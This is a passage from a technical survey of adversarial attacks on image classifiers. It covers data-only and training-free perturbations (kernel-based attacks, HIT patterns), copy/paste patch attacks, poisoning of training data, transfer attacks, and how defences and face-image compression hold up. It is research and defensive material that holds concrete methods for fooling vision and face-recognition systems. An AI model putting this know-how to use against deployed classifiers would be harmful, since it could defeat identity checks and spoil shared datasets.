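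None of these studies tested an unguided pattern and an unguided shape on the same images and networks with the same limit on how much the image could change. HIT also differs from a white ellipse in several ways at once, because it covers the whole image, repeats itself and is full of fine detail. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a random texture on a person's clothes barely lowered a detector's average precision, but an optimised texture pushed it below 5.32% for the undefended detector and most of the defended ones. Fine detail confined to the person was therefore not enough to lower precision much, although a random texture is not a regular pattern.

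HIT's ablations come closest to separating these factors. One large set of twelve circles, without any repetition of the tile, still worked on 64.8% of images, so covering the image with fine detail has a strong effect even without repetition. The density test reduced each tile to a single circle but kept all 36 tiles. No ablation combined the two changes by testing a single circle in a single tile, which would have been a lone shape under the same small perturbation budget. It would also help to test the opposite case, a small patch of dense circles placed on the object at full contrast without consulting a model.

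## 2021–2026: perturbations computed from labelled examples without training a classifier

An attack built from a labelled dataset alone has no surrogate model to take gradients from, so it can work only if the labelled images are enough to predict what a network trained on them will be sensitive to. Research into why adversarial examples exist gives some reasons to expect that they are, and a formula for very wide networks provides a way to calculate the prediction.

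### Class signals that are useful but fragile

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on real but fragile patterns in their training data. Tsilivis and Kempe describe two experiments behind this argument. In the first, Ilyas's group perturbed images until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. For example, a dog that the network classified as a cat would be labelled as a cat in the new training set. Every label would look wrong to a person, but the new classifier still did better than chance on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In the second experiment, the group tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images, and a classifier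 trained normally on the resulting images had some resistance to attack.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, Tsilivis and Kempe define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, and they use the sign of that number as a guess at the label. They define the feature's usefulness as the share of images for which the guess is right, and its robustness as the share for which the guess stays right under every perturbation within the budget.

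Suppose a faint stripe pattern has strength +0.02 in every picture of a car and −0.02 in every picture of a plane. Its sign always gives the right label, so its usefulness is 100%. An attacker who can shift the stripes by 0.03 can reverse the sign in every picture, so its robustness is 0%. Training a network only to get labels right does not penalize it for using such a pattern.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for patterns of this kind inside trained networks. For each class, they moved images from other classes to the edge of that class, measured how sharply the decision boundary curved there in every direction, and averaged the results. Each direction is a fixed pattern that can be added to an image at any strength. Along the most curved directions, adding more of the pattern steadily pushed nearly all images into the class or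 out of it. One network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled a deer as a frog after mild diamond-shaped stripes were added to the picture, and the same stripes had the same effect on most other pictures.

The networks also used these directions for ordinary classification. When Jetley and colleagues kept only a fairly small number of the most curved directions in the images, accuracy often stayed close to normal. The flattest directions contributed little to accuracy. Most of the perturbation from three standard attacks also lay in the directions that mattered for accuracy.

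A defender therefore can't simply discard the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking each attacked image and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. They had prepared the perturbations without this step.

| Size after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original perturbation | Three times as strong | Ten times as strong |
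|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 77.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the image seems to stop most attacks, but strengthening the perturbation restores most of their effect. Even at ten times the original strength, the perturbation's L2 norm is only about 1.5% to 2% of the image's. Shrinking also lowers accuracy on clean images, because it removes detail that helps identify objects.

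These results suggest that an attacker who knew a dataset's fragile class signals would know in which directions to perturb inputs, but they don't show that the attacker could find those signals without a network. Ilyas's group took its perturbations from a trained classifier, and Jetley and colleagues computed their directions from the networks' gradients and curvature.

### Whether networks trained on the same data agree

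A perturbation computed from data alone also has to work on a network whose random starting weights the attacker never sees. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give an argument for why this is possible. They distinguish "data-space" attacks, which change the input, from "representation-space" attacks, which change the numbers inside the network. ("Data-space" says nothing about whether the attacker has a dataset.)

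Consider a network $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $m$ internal numbers and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. A second network can compute exactly the same function from different internal numbers, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, with last-layer weights $Q^\top w$, because the matrix $Q$ cancels:

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks. If an attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the change in the second output is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. For the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$ of the effect on the first, or 3.5% with $m = 512$ internal numbers.

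The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so the result for input changes is true almost by definition. The argument depends on the empirical claim that networks trained on similar data with similar losses learn similar functions. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, then optimised universal perturbations to move 20 images from one class to another. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the optimisation. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on those networks, although some at the first layer transferred.

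The budgets in this test ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about four times 16/255, and agreement under such large changes is weaker evidence than agreement under small ones. Baluja and Fischer's 2017 generator usually failed on a network that differed from its training classifier only in its starting weights. Evidently, shared data and architecture don't guarantee that an attack will transfer, because the attack also has to exploit something the networks have in common rather than a quirk of one.

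Tsilivis and Kempe found closer agreement in very wide networks. They trained networks from three random starting points and compared the gradients of the loss with respect to the image. The gradients differed very little between networks and clustered around a single gradient that one can compute before training.

### From training data to a perturbation

That common gradient comes from the neural tangent kernel. For a network with weights $w$, the kernel value of two inputs is

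$$k(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

The kernel value for two images is positive if changing the weights to raise the output for one also raises it for the other, so a training step on one image affects the prediction for the other. In most networks, the kernel changes as the weights change. Each weight changes less as the layers get wider, and in the limit of infinite width, with suitable initial weights and a small learning rate, the kernel stays constant during training. Researchers call this the "lazy" regime.

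A constant kernel makes it possible to write down the result of training without carrying it out. Let $X$ be the $n$ training images, $Y$ their labels, and $H$ the $n$-by-$n$ table of kernel values between all pairs of training images. For training on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$, the average prediction over random starting weights at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = k(x,X)\,H^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta H t}\right)Y.$$

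The exponential fades as training continues, which leaves

$$f(x) = k(x,X)\,H^{-1}Y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = H^{-1}Y.$$

The prediction for a new image is the sum of its similarities to the training images, each weighted by that training image's coefficient $\alpha_i$. The inverse of $H$ corrects for overlap among the training images, so ten near-copies of one image don't count ten times.

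*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) used this formula to alter training images so that networks trained on them would do badly on clean images. In 2022, Tsilivis and Kempe used it to alter test images instead. Their attack has four steps.

1. Compute $H$ from the training images and solve for the coefficients $\alpha$. This happens only once.
2. For the image under attack, compute the gradient $\nabla f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla_x k(x,x_i)$.
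3. Turn $f(x)$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and take the usual cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is $(\sigma(f(x)) - \hat{y})\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is 1 for the label +1 and 0 for the label −1.
4. Take a gradient-sign step. The sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the factor in front of $\nabla f(x)$ is negative for the label +1 and positive for −1. Only its sign matters, which gives

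$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla f(x)\right).$$

With more than two classes, the attacker computes one output per class. The step lowers the score of the true class and raises the others in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived versions that work on the scores directly, without a loss function, and saw little difference in practice.

### A worked example, and the difference from class averages

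Take images with only two pixels and the simplest kernel, the dot product $k(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. The training set has the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, 1) with label −1. Each point has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so $H$ is the identity matrix and the coefficients are 1 and −1. For a new point $(x_1,x_2)$, the formula gives

$$f(x) = 1\cdot x_1 + (-1)\cdot x_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

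The test point (0.6, 0.5) with label +1 scores 0.1, so the prediction is correct. The gradient is (1, −1), so the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the first pixel and adds it to the second. The score becomes $0.1 - 2\varepsilon$, which turns negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.05. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the point moves to (0.54, 0.56) and scores −0.02.

Here the kernel attack uses the same pattern as the simpler attack that subtracts one class average from the other. The two differ once the training points overlap. Keep the point (1, 0) with label +1, but replace the other with (1, 1), again with label −1. The kernel table and coefficients are now

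$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = H^{-1}Y = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = 3x_1 - 2(x_1+x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2.$$

The class averages differ only in the second pixel, so an attack based on them doesn't change the first. The fitted predictor has no constant term, so it uses the first pixel to set its threshold. For the point (0.9, 0.3) with label +1, the predictor's score is 0.3. The kernel attack changes both pixels and succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1, while the class-average attack requires $\varepsilon$ above 0.15. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, makes a related correction by adjusting the difference between class averages for how pixels vary together within each class.

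With a dot-product kernel, the gradient is the same for every image, so one pattern and its negative serve the whole dataset. The kernel of a real network gives a gradient that depends on the image. For the two-layer network that Tsilivis and Kempe attacked, it is

$$k(x,x') = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right) x\cdot x',$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two images. With the first pair of training points, this kernel gives the test point (0.6, 0.5) a score of about 0.107. The gradient has the same signs as before, so the attack again succeeds above 0.05.

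### Tests on wide two-layer networks

Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units and tried to fool them with the kernel perturbations.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | ten digits | cars against planes |
| Training images | full training set | 5,000 of each class |
| Budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Networks per dataset and width | 3 | 3 |
| Final accuracy under the network's own gradient attack | 0% | 0% |
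| Final accuracy under the kernel attack | 0% | 0% |

The networks had one hidden layer, and training changed only that layer's weights. The output weights kept their random starting values of +1 or −1. Training ran for 100,000 passes over the data at a small learning rate, which kept the networks close to the lazy regime.

With two classes, random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 0% means that the perturbation moved every test image across the decision boundary. Accuracy also fell at a similar rate under both attacks as training progressed. For these networks, an attack computed from only the training images and the architecture therefore reduced accuracy as much as one that used the trained weights.

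However, an accuracy of 0% is only a rough test of how well the kernel matches the network. Suppose all pixels matter equally and the kernel gets the sign right for three-quarters of them. The wrong changes then cancel a third of the right ones, so the perturbation has half the effect of the ideal one. With a large perturbation budget, that may still be enough to fool an undefended network on every image. Budgets at which an attack computed from the network itself only sometimes succeeds would give a more sensitive test.

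Two choices in the set-up also favoured the kernel. First, Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the network's initial, untrained output from its predictions, because the kernel formula doesn't include that output. A real victim's predictions would still include it, and the attacker couldn't know its value. Second, they matched the kernel's time scale to the networks' by hand at the thousandth pass and extrapolated from there. An attacker who expects the victim to have trained to convergence can avoid this matching by using the formula for unlimited training time.

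### Splitting the perturbation into features

The kernel also gives a way to find fragile class signals directly. Any table like $H$ splits into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the prediction splits with it:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, k(x,X)\, v_i v_i^\top Y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each $f^{(i)}$ as one feature of the model. They measured its usefulness on held-out images and its robustness by attacking the feature alone with one gradient-sign step.

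Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. In the car-and-plane data, the fourth feature seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many others look like noise to a person, and they predicted the label better than chance but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. This supports Ilyas's account, since useful but fragile features can be computed directly from the labelled images and an architecture.

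The formula for $f_t$ explains the order in which a wide network learns these features. By time $t$, the network has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of feature $i$, so a feature with an eigenvalue 100 times larger grows 100 times faster at the start. The network learns the robust features first. Learning the fragile ones later raises its accuracy but makes it easier to fool.

Tsilivis and Kempe rebuilt the predictor from only its most robust features. This gave some robustness for cars and planes, but for the ten MNIST digits, they could not get useful accuracy without making the predictor easy to fool again.

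### What the attacker has to know and compute

The kernel attacker needs no weights and no queries, but the method has other demands.

The attacker needs the training labels $Y$ but can guess the label $y$ of the image under attack from the sign of $f(x)$, then push the score towards the opposite sign. In the experiments, the kernel used exactly the images on which the networks were trained. An attacker with a different sample from the same source would get different coefficients, and the experiments don't show how much that would weaken the attack.

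The kernel also has to match an architecture, though there is some evidence that a rough match might be enough. Tsilivis and Kempe compared seven kernels, from fully connected and convolutional networks of different depths, and the five leading features of a sample image looked much the same in all of them. But an attack benefits most from fragile features, and the leading ones are mostly robust. Tsilivis and Kempe also attacked only networks with the same architecture as the kernel.

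$H$ grows with the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images it has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images it would have 1.6 trillion entries, or about 6.6 terabytes. Solving for the coefficients the standard way takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images, so ImageNet would take nearly 17,000 times as long as the smaller set.

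Many architectures have no short formula for the kernel. For these, Tsilivis and Kempe suggest estimating it from a few networks with random, untrained weights, so the attack would still require no training. For networks as large as ResNet-18 or the language model BERT, this may take far more computation than training a surrogate. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023), Engel, Wang and colleagues computed a simplified kernel from the weights of trained networks. This took 389 hours on a high-end graphics card for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 1,371 hours for a ResNet-34. For BERT, the kernel took 1,200 hours, while fine-tuning the model had taken only a few minutes.

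### Where practical networks depart from the theory

The kernel formula describes networks that stay in the lazy regime, and most practical networks don't. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 changed a great deal early in training and more slowly afterwards. An attacker who has only data can compute the starting kernel, but the trained victim network has a different one.

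The kernel changed more during adversarial training than during ordinary training, settled after a few passes over the data, and gave more weight to robust features. The starting kernel should therefore be an especially poor guide to an adversarially trained network, although the attack was not tested on one.

Engel and colleagues object more directly that, in Tsilivis and Kempe's own plots, the similarity between the kernel's gradients and those of the wide networks falls as training goes on. They conclude that the infinite-width kernel is not a good stand-in for a network under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe describe the same plots as showing "very strong alignment" throughout training. These readings are compatible, since the similarity can fall and still be high enough for the attack to work. But if the match gets worse even in networks chosen to suit the theory, there is little reason to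 expect a good one in ordinary networks.

Engel and colleagues also trained small networks, with three layers of 100 units, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They computed a kernel from each trained network and used it to fit a support vector machine, a standard classifier that works from kernel values. They then attacked both the networks and the support vector machines with seven steps of PGD. The support vector machines were much easier to fool than the networks they were meant to imitate, and the gap changed as the perturbation budget grew.

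This is weaker evidence against the 2022 attack than it may seem, because the experiment took its kernels from trained networks of finite width and did not use the infinite-width formula. A kernel classifier that is easier to fool than its network can also give the attacker a useful direction for the perturbation. But a kernel from the trained weights contains information about the victim that a dataset-only attacker lacks. If even that kernel is a poor guide to how the network responds to attack, one computed before training will probably be no better.

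Engel and colleagues found that kernels from trained networks, including a ResNet-18, were useful for explaining the networks' predictions on ordinary images. So the approximation can be good on clean data but fail under attack.

Yuan and Wu's training-time attack gives some indirect evidence about a wider range of networks. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, conclude that kernel-based attacks transfer well between models. They also found that adversarial training and image transformations weaken Yuan and Wu's method, and that several newer methods do better. Perturbations from the kernel formula can thus affect networks outside the theory, at least if those networks train on them. Fooling an already trained network by slightly changing one image is a different task, which the 2022 experiments cover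 only for two-layer networks.

### Pasting one natural image into another

A copy/paste attack seems to be an easier way to attack a classifier using only data. The attacker pastes part of one ordinary photograph into another, and the classifier mislabels the result. For example, an ImageNet classifier can label a picture of a cat next to an envelope as "carton".

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for such pairs to help people find flaws in a network. Their method, SNAFUE, starts with a source class and a target class.

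1. An image generator produces ten artificial patches, which the method optimises to make the network label source images as the target class.
2. The network under test processes these patches and 265,457 natural images, and the method records the activations of its second-to-last layer.
3. The method picks the 300 natural images whose activations most resemble those of the artificial patches. It leaves out any for which the network already ranks the target class among its top ten.
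4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source images, and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

SNAFUE is a white-box attack, even though its patch is an ordinary photograph. Choosing the photograph requires the victim model's gradients in the first step, its internal activations in the second and its outputs in the last two.

The main experiment paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. The results give the number of patches that worked on at least half of the attempts, after allowing for images that the network already assigned to the target class.

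| Patches | Worked at least half the time |
|---|---|
| All SNAFUE patches, similar classes | 6.9% of 50,000 |
| Best SNAFUE patch for each pair, similar classes | 19.3% of 5,000 |
| Control: centres of target-class photographs, similar classes | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE patches, clothing to traffic objects | 0.1% of 1,000 |

The control comes closest to a dataset-only attack. An attacker with labelled images can cut out the middle of a target-class photograph and paste it into another image without using any network, and in this test such patches worked more often than SNAFUE's. However, Casper and colleagues chose the pairs of classes based on which ones the network confused, and they screened the control patches on the network at the same ratio as SNAFUE's. An attacker who skipped the screening would probably succeed less often.

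A control patch also usually shows the target object. If someone pastes a printer into a picture of a photocopier, "printer" is a reasonable label, so the edited image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. SNAFUE's patches are more interesting because they mostly show something other than the target.

Some of the flaws that SNAFUE found seem to come from the dataset. The network tended to label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle when the picture also showed a young child, which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training photographs. Someone could look for such biases without a model by counting which objects appear together in labelled images. Other flaws, such as associating parallel lines with "spatula", seem to depend on how the network represents images and would be harder to guess from the data.

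### Spoiling the training data with a linear classifier

A related line of work alters training images instead of test images, so that anyone who trains on a copy of the data gets a useless model. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) makes the perturbations using only a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. After training this classifier on the clean images, the method gives every image a perturbation of at most 8/255 from which the classifier can predict the label, and makes what remains of the image as uninformative to the classifier as possible. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 12.77% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.11% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. Making the perturbations took less than a minute on a graphics card, while one earlier method needed more than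 15 hours. Liu and colleagues found that the altered data made deep networks behave more like linear ones, so simple class signals planted in the training set can dominate what a deep network learns. The method is not strictly a dataset-only attack, because it trains a classifier and has to change the data before the victim trains on it. It also needs control of nearly the whole training set, since test accuracy does not fall much when only part of the data is perturbed.

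## Comparing the three approaches on equal terms

In published figures, a drawn pattern looks stronger than most trained generators, and the kernel attack looks stronger than either. The table gives one main result for each of ten methods and lists what an attacker needs to reproduce it. Budgets are in steps out of 255, and a blank cell means the figure is missing. "Labels changed" is the fooling rate. "Wrong labels" includes the network's ordinary errors, while "correct images lost" counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

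| Method | Needed before the attack | Needed for each image | Cost per image | Budget | Test images | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, image-specific | victim's weights, training images | trained generator | 0.28 ms | 10 | ImageNet | labels changed | 80.8%, VGG-16 |
| NAG | victim's weights, 10,000 images | nothing | | 10 | ImageNet | labels changed | 88.3%, six networks |
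| Class impressions | victim's weights | nothing | | 10 | ImageNet | labels changed | 76.4%, six networks |
| LTP | pretrained surrogate, ImageNet images | trained generator | | 16 | ImageNet, 1,000 images | wrong labels | 75.1%, 13 networks |
| Adversarial Example Games | labelled data like the victim's, its architecture | trained generator, true label | | 8 | CIFAR-10 | success rate | 87.0% |
| Prototypical reconstruction | 20 labelled images | self-trained auto-encoder | 300 gradient steps | 25.5 | ImageNet, 5,000 images | accuracy left | 31.3%, eight networks |
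| Perlin noise, median pattern | nothing | nothing | | 16 | ImageNet, 5,000 images | wrong labels | 57.7%, Inception v3 |
| Checkerboard | nothing | nothing | | 25.5 | ImageNet | accuracy left | 25.3%, eight networks |
| HIT | nothing | nothing | one blur | 25.5 | ImageNet, 10,000 images | correct images lost | 98.1%, ten networks |
| Kernel attack | labelled training set, architecture | the same training set | 10,000 kernel gradients | 8 | CIFAR-10, cars and planes | accuracy left | 0%, wide two-layer networks |

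The results in the last column can't be ranked directly because the test conditions differ. For accuracy left, a lower number means a stronger attack. The budgets differ by a factor of three, and HIT's success falls from 98.1% to 88.7% when its budget drops from 25.5 to 16. The victims differ even more. The kernel attack's perfect score comes from two-layer networks that only had to tell cars from planes, whereas LTP's average, from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers four transformers and five defences. HIT's test set also contains only photographs that all ten networks classified correctly, which are probably easier to recognise than most and so harder to attack.

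Some papers contain a smaller comparison under matched conditions. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* compares HIT with several transfer attacks on the same 10,000 images at a budget of 16. The strongest transfer attack combined momentum, random resizing and patch-sized steps. When prepared on ResNet-152, it fooled the other nine networks on an average of 88.84% of images, compared with 88.79% for HIT. With VGG-19 or Inception v3 as the surrogate, the transfer attack's success rate was only about 66%. A hand-designed pattern can therefore match a respectable transfer attack on ordinary convolutional networks, at least when the transfer attack stops after ten steps, as it did here.

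### One set of results, two metrics

The same paper shows how much the results depend on how they are counted. It tested attacks on three hardened networks from a study of feature denoising. On average, these networks misclassified 11.6% of the clean images. The transfer attacks in the table used four surrogate models at once.

| Attack | Wrong labels | Increase over clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | |
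| Transfer attack with random resizing | 12.3% | 0.8 points |
| Strongest transfer attack | 15.1% | 3.5 points |
| HIT | 16.9% | 5.3 points |

The networks give 1.4 times as many wrong labels under HIT as under the attack with random resizing, but HIT adds about seven times as many errors. The images, networks and perturbations are the same in both columns.

Subtracting the errors that networks make on clean images also changes comparisons between defences. On three networks with ensemble adversarial training, HIT produced 56.9% wrong labels, 3.4 times as many as on the denoising networks. The ensemble-trained networks made almost no errors on clean images, so HIT added 54.7 percentage points to their error rate, about ten times as much as it added for the denoising networks.

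### Unequal access and early stopping

Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks have different access to information. Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. One of their examples is ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogates to choose its search directions. It needed 1,242 queries per image on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, a random search without surrogates. They then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying ordinary transfer examples first and running Square Attack only on images where these failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the attack succeeded on every image.

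Tsilivis and Kempe compared the kernel attack with one that used the victim's own gradients, but not with an attack built on a surrogate model trained on the same labelled data. The kernel attack has to beat the surrogate attack to be useful in practice.

A fixed number of steps can also distort results. Researchers usually stop untargeted transfer attacks after 10 steps. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues started with the 40-step limit used in earlier work, then allowed each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. The success rate of an attack that combines momentum with random resizing rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. This attack also overtook another that had been slightly ahead at equal step counts, because its steps take about half as long.

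In these tests, success on the surrogate reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victim kept rising for much longer. Against an adversarially trained victim, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate's loss kept growing. An attacker who sees only the surrogate would therefore stop too early in the first case and too late in the second. Hand-designed patterns avoid this stopping problem, and with trained generators it arises during training instead.

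Suya and colleagues also object to easy tests. With a large enough budget, almost every untargeted attack on an ordinary network succeeds nearly all the time, which hides the differences between attacks. Halving the budget to 8/255 lowered some attacks' success rates below 60%, and against an adversarially trained network the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. HIT's 98.1% and the kernel attack's 0% remaining accuracy both come from easy tests like these.

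### Without the victim's data or label list

To measure how much transfer attacks gain from sharing the victim's training data, Jalwana and colleagues compared surrogates trained on web images they had scraped with surrogates trained on ImageNet. The victims were ImageNet classifiers in both cases, and the table gives their average drop in accuracy.

| Surrogates | Scraped images, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
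|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Sharing data and labels with the victim model added 4 to 14 points. Jalwana and colleagues correctly conclude that the usual tests overestimate transfer, but the generators kept at least four-fifths of their effect without the shared data. The comparison changes both the images and the number of classes, so it can't separate their effects.

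The number of classes matters. For three surrogates trained on scraped images, the drop was 33.6% with two classes, 40.3% with 14 and 53.9% with 24, although one group of four surrogates did slightly better with 14 classes than with 24. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a network with few classes can tell them apart using features that have little to do with the object.

Even in their "pure" setting, however, they trained and tested the generators on six classes, such as tanks and koalas, that both the surrogates and the victims had learned to recognise. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim's labels could not ensure this overlap, so the true loss from ignorance is probably greater than 4 to 14 points.

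Keeping the victim's training data secret most affects attacks that start from the labelled training set. A hand-designed pattern doesn't need those data, and a generator can use a surrogate model trained on other data. The kernel attack uses only the images, their labels and an assumed architecture. Its perturbation depends on the coefficients $\alpha = H^{-1}Y$, where the table of kernel values $H$ depends on the images and $Y$ depends on the labels. Tsilivis and Kempe gave the attacker exactly the images that the victims had trained on, which is the most favourable case for the attack.

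The attacker could instead scrape and label new images and use those in the formula. Jalwana's results suggest this might work, since networks trained on different pictures of the same things evidently share weaknesses. The results are less encouraging about the label list, because attacks built on surrogates with few classes transferred worst. Tsilivis and Kempe tested the kernel attack only on tasks with two and ten classes, with the same label list for attacker and victim.

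### Adversarial training

Defences are a harder test, but no study has run all three approaches through the same test. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255, the standard used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. They count an attack as successful when it changes the network's label, so the network's ordinary errors don't inflate the success rate.

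TREMBA, one of the 13 attacks, uses a trained generator and searches over its inputs by querying the victim. It changed 89.6% of labels on an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.6% on one hardened by adversarial training. A universal perturbation prepared on a standard network changed about 7% of labels on the ordinary network and about 1% on hardened ones. Square Attack, which also depends on queries, was the most successful against the hardened ResNet-50, at 16.1%. Giving the transfer attacks five times as many steps raised their success on the hardened network by at most about 3 points, so stopping too early doesn't explain their failures.

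In the 2026 benchmark, LTP scored 41.1% against an adversarially trained network. This is consistent with these results, because the budget there was four times as large and the network would probably have made most of the errors without an attack. Both studies suggest that a generator trained on ordinary surrogates achieves little against such a network.

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. Success against defended victims rose by 6.4 points on average. The success rate of BASES, which uses the victim's outputs to reweight a group of surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the most robust models. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the same change lowered success by 35 points on average. An attacker therefore has to guess whether the victim is defended when choosing surrogates, and a HIT user faces a similar choice over tile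 size.

There is less evidence on fixed patterns, and it consists mainly of HIT's mixed results at 16/255. Djilani and colleagues did not test such patterns, so the patterns' performance at 4/255 is unknown.

The kernel attack has not been tested on adversarially trained networks, whose kernels change most during training. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the same labelled data could train it adversarially, but the kernel attacker has no equally simple adjustment.

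### Compressing a face to one kilobyte

Hurtik and Sochor study how to store face photographs in the barcodes of identity documents, where a picture may have to fit into 1,024 or even 512 bytes. They asked whether such heavy compression also removes adversarial perturbations, and tested three attacks:

- a training-free attack that, like HIT, suppresses an image's fine detail and adds other fine detail
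- an attack in the style of prototypical reconstruction, using a small auto-encoder trained on 3,854 photographs of 400 other people
- an attack that uses CLIP as its surrogate.

The comparison measured damage by the cosine similarity between a face-recognition network's features for the original and altered photographs, averaged over four networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), similarity fell from 1 to 0.632 under the training-free attack, 0.628 under the auto-encoder attack and 0.761 under the CLIP attack. The training-free and auto-encoder results also differed by at most 0.014 at budgets of 0.03 and 0.10.

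This is the closest thing to a matched test of a training-free perturbation and a self-trained surrogate. The two performed equally well, even though the surrogate's auto-encoder was trained on nearly 200 times as many images as Li and colleagues allowed. Without a random-noise control, it is unclear how much of their effect comes from the pattern and how much from the amount of change to the image.

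The next table shows how much damage remained after compression to 1,024 bytes. For each codec, it gives the similarity between the original and the compressed clean face, minus the similarity between the original and the compressed altered face. The last column gives the equal error rate on clean faces, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common.

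| Codec | Training-free | Auto-encoder | CLIP | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.368 | 0.372 | 0.239 | |
| JPEG 2000 | 0.069 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 3.23% |
| JPEG | 0.261 | 0.280 | 0.099 | 0.25% |
| WebP | 0.305 | 0.327 | 0.151 | 0.09% |
| Hurtik and Sochor's larger codec | 0.333 | 0.299 | 0.137 | 0.14% |

Compression can shrink the difference either by repairing the altered face or by damaging the clean one so badly that the attack can do little further harm. At 512 bytes, JPEG 2000 reduces the difference under the training-free attack to 0.005, but its equal error rate on clean photographs rises to 19.5%, so the system is hardly protected.

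The three codecs that keep faces recognisable at 1,024 bytes leave between 71% and 90% of the damage from the two stronger attacks. These figures fit the trade-off Hurtik and Sochor describe between removing perturbations and preserving identity. The attacks they tested were also not adapted to the codec. An attacker who knew which codec a document system used could optimise a perturbation to survive it, so the measured protection is probably an upper limit.

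### Does the labelled training set help?

The main objection to dataset-only construction is that the attacker must collect a labelled training set and invert a large matrix, yet the method has been shown to work only on small problems. HIT, which uses a pattern of circles, needs no data and works on ordinary ImageNet networks. It also changed the labels that Google's Cloud Vision service gave to example photographs (a fish became a "reptile" and a "turtle"), although the paper gives no success rate for that test.

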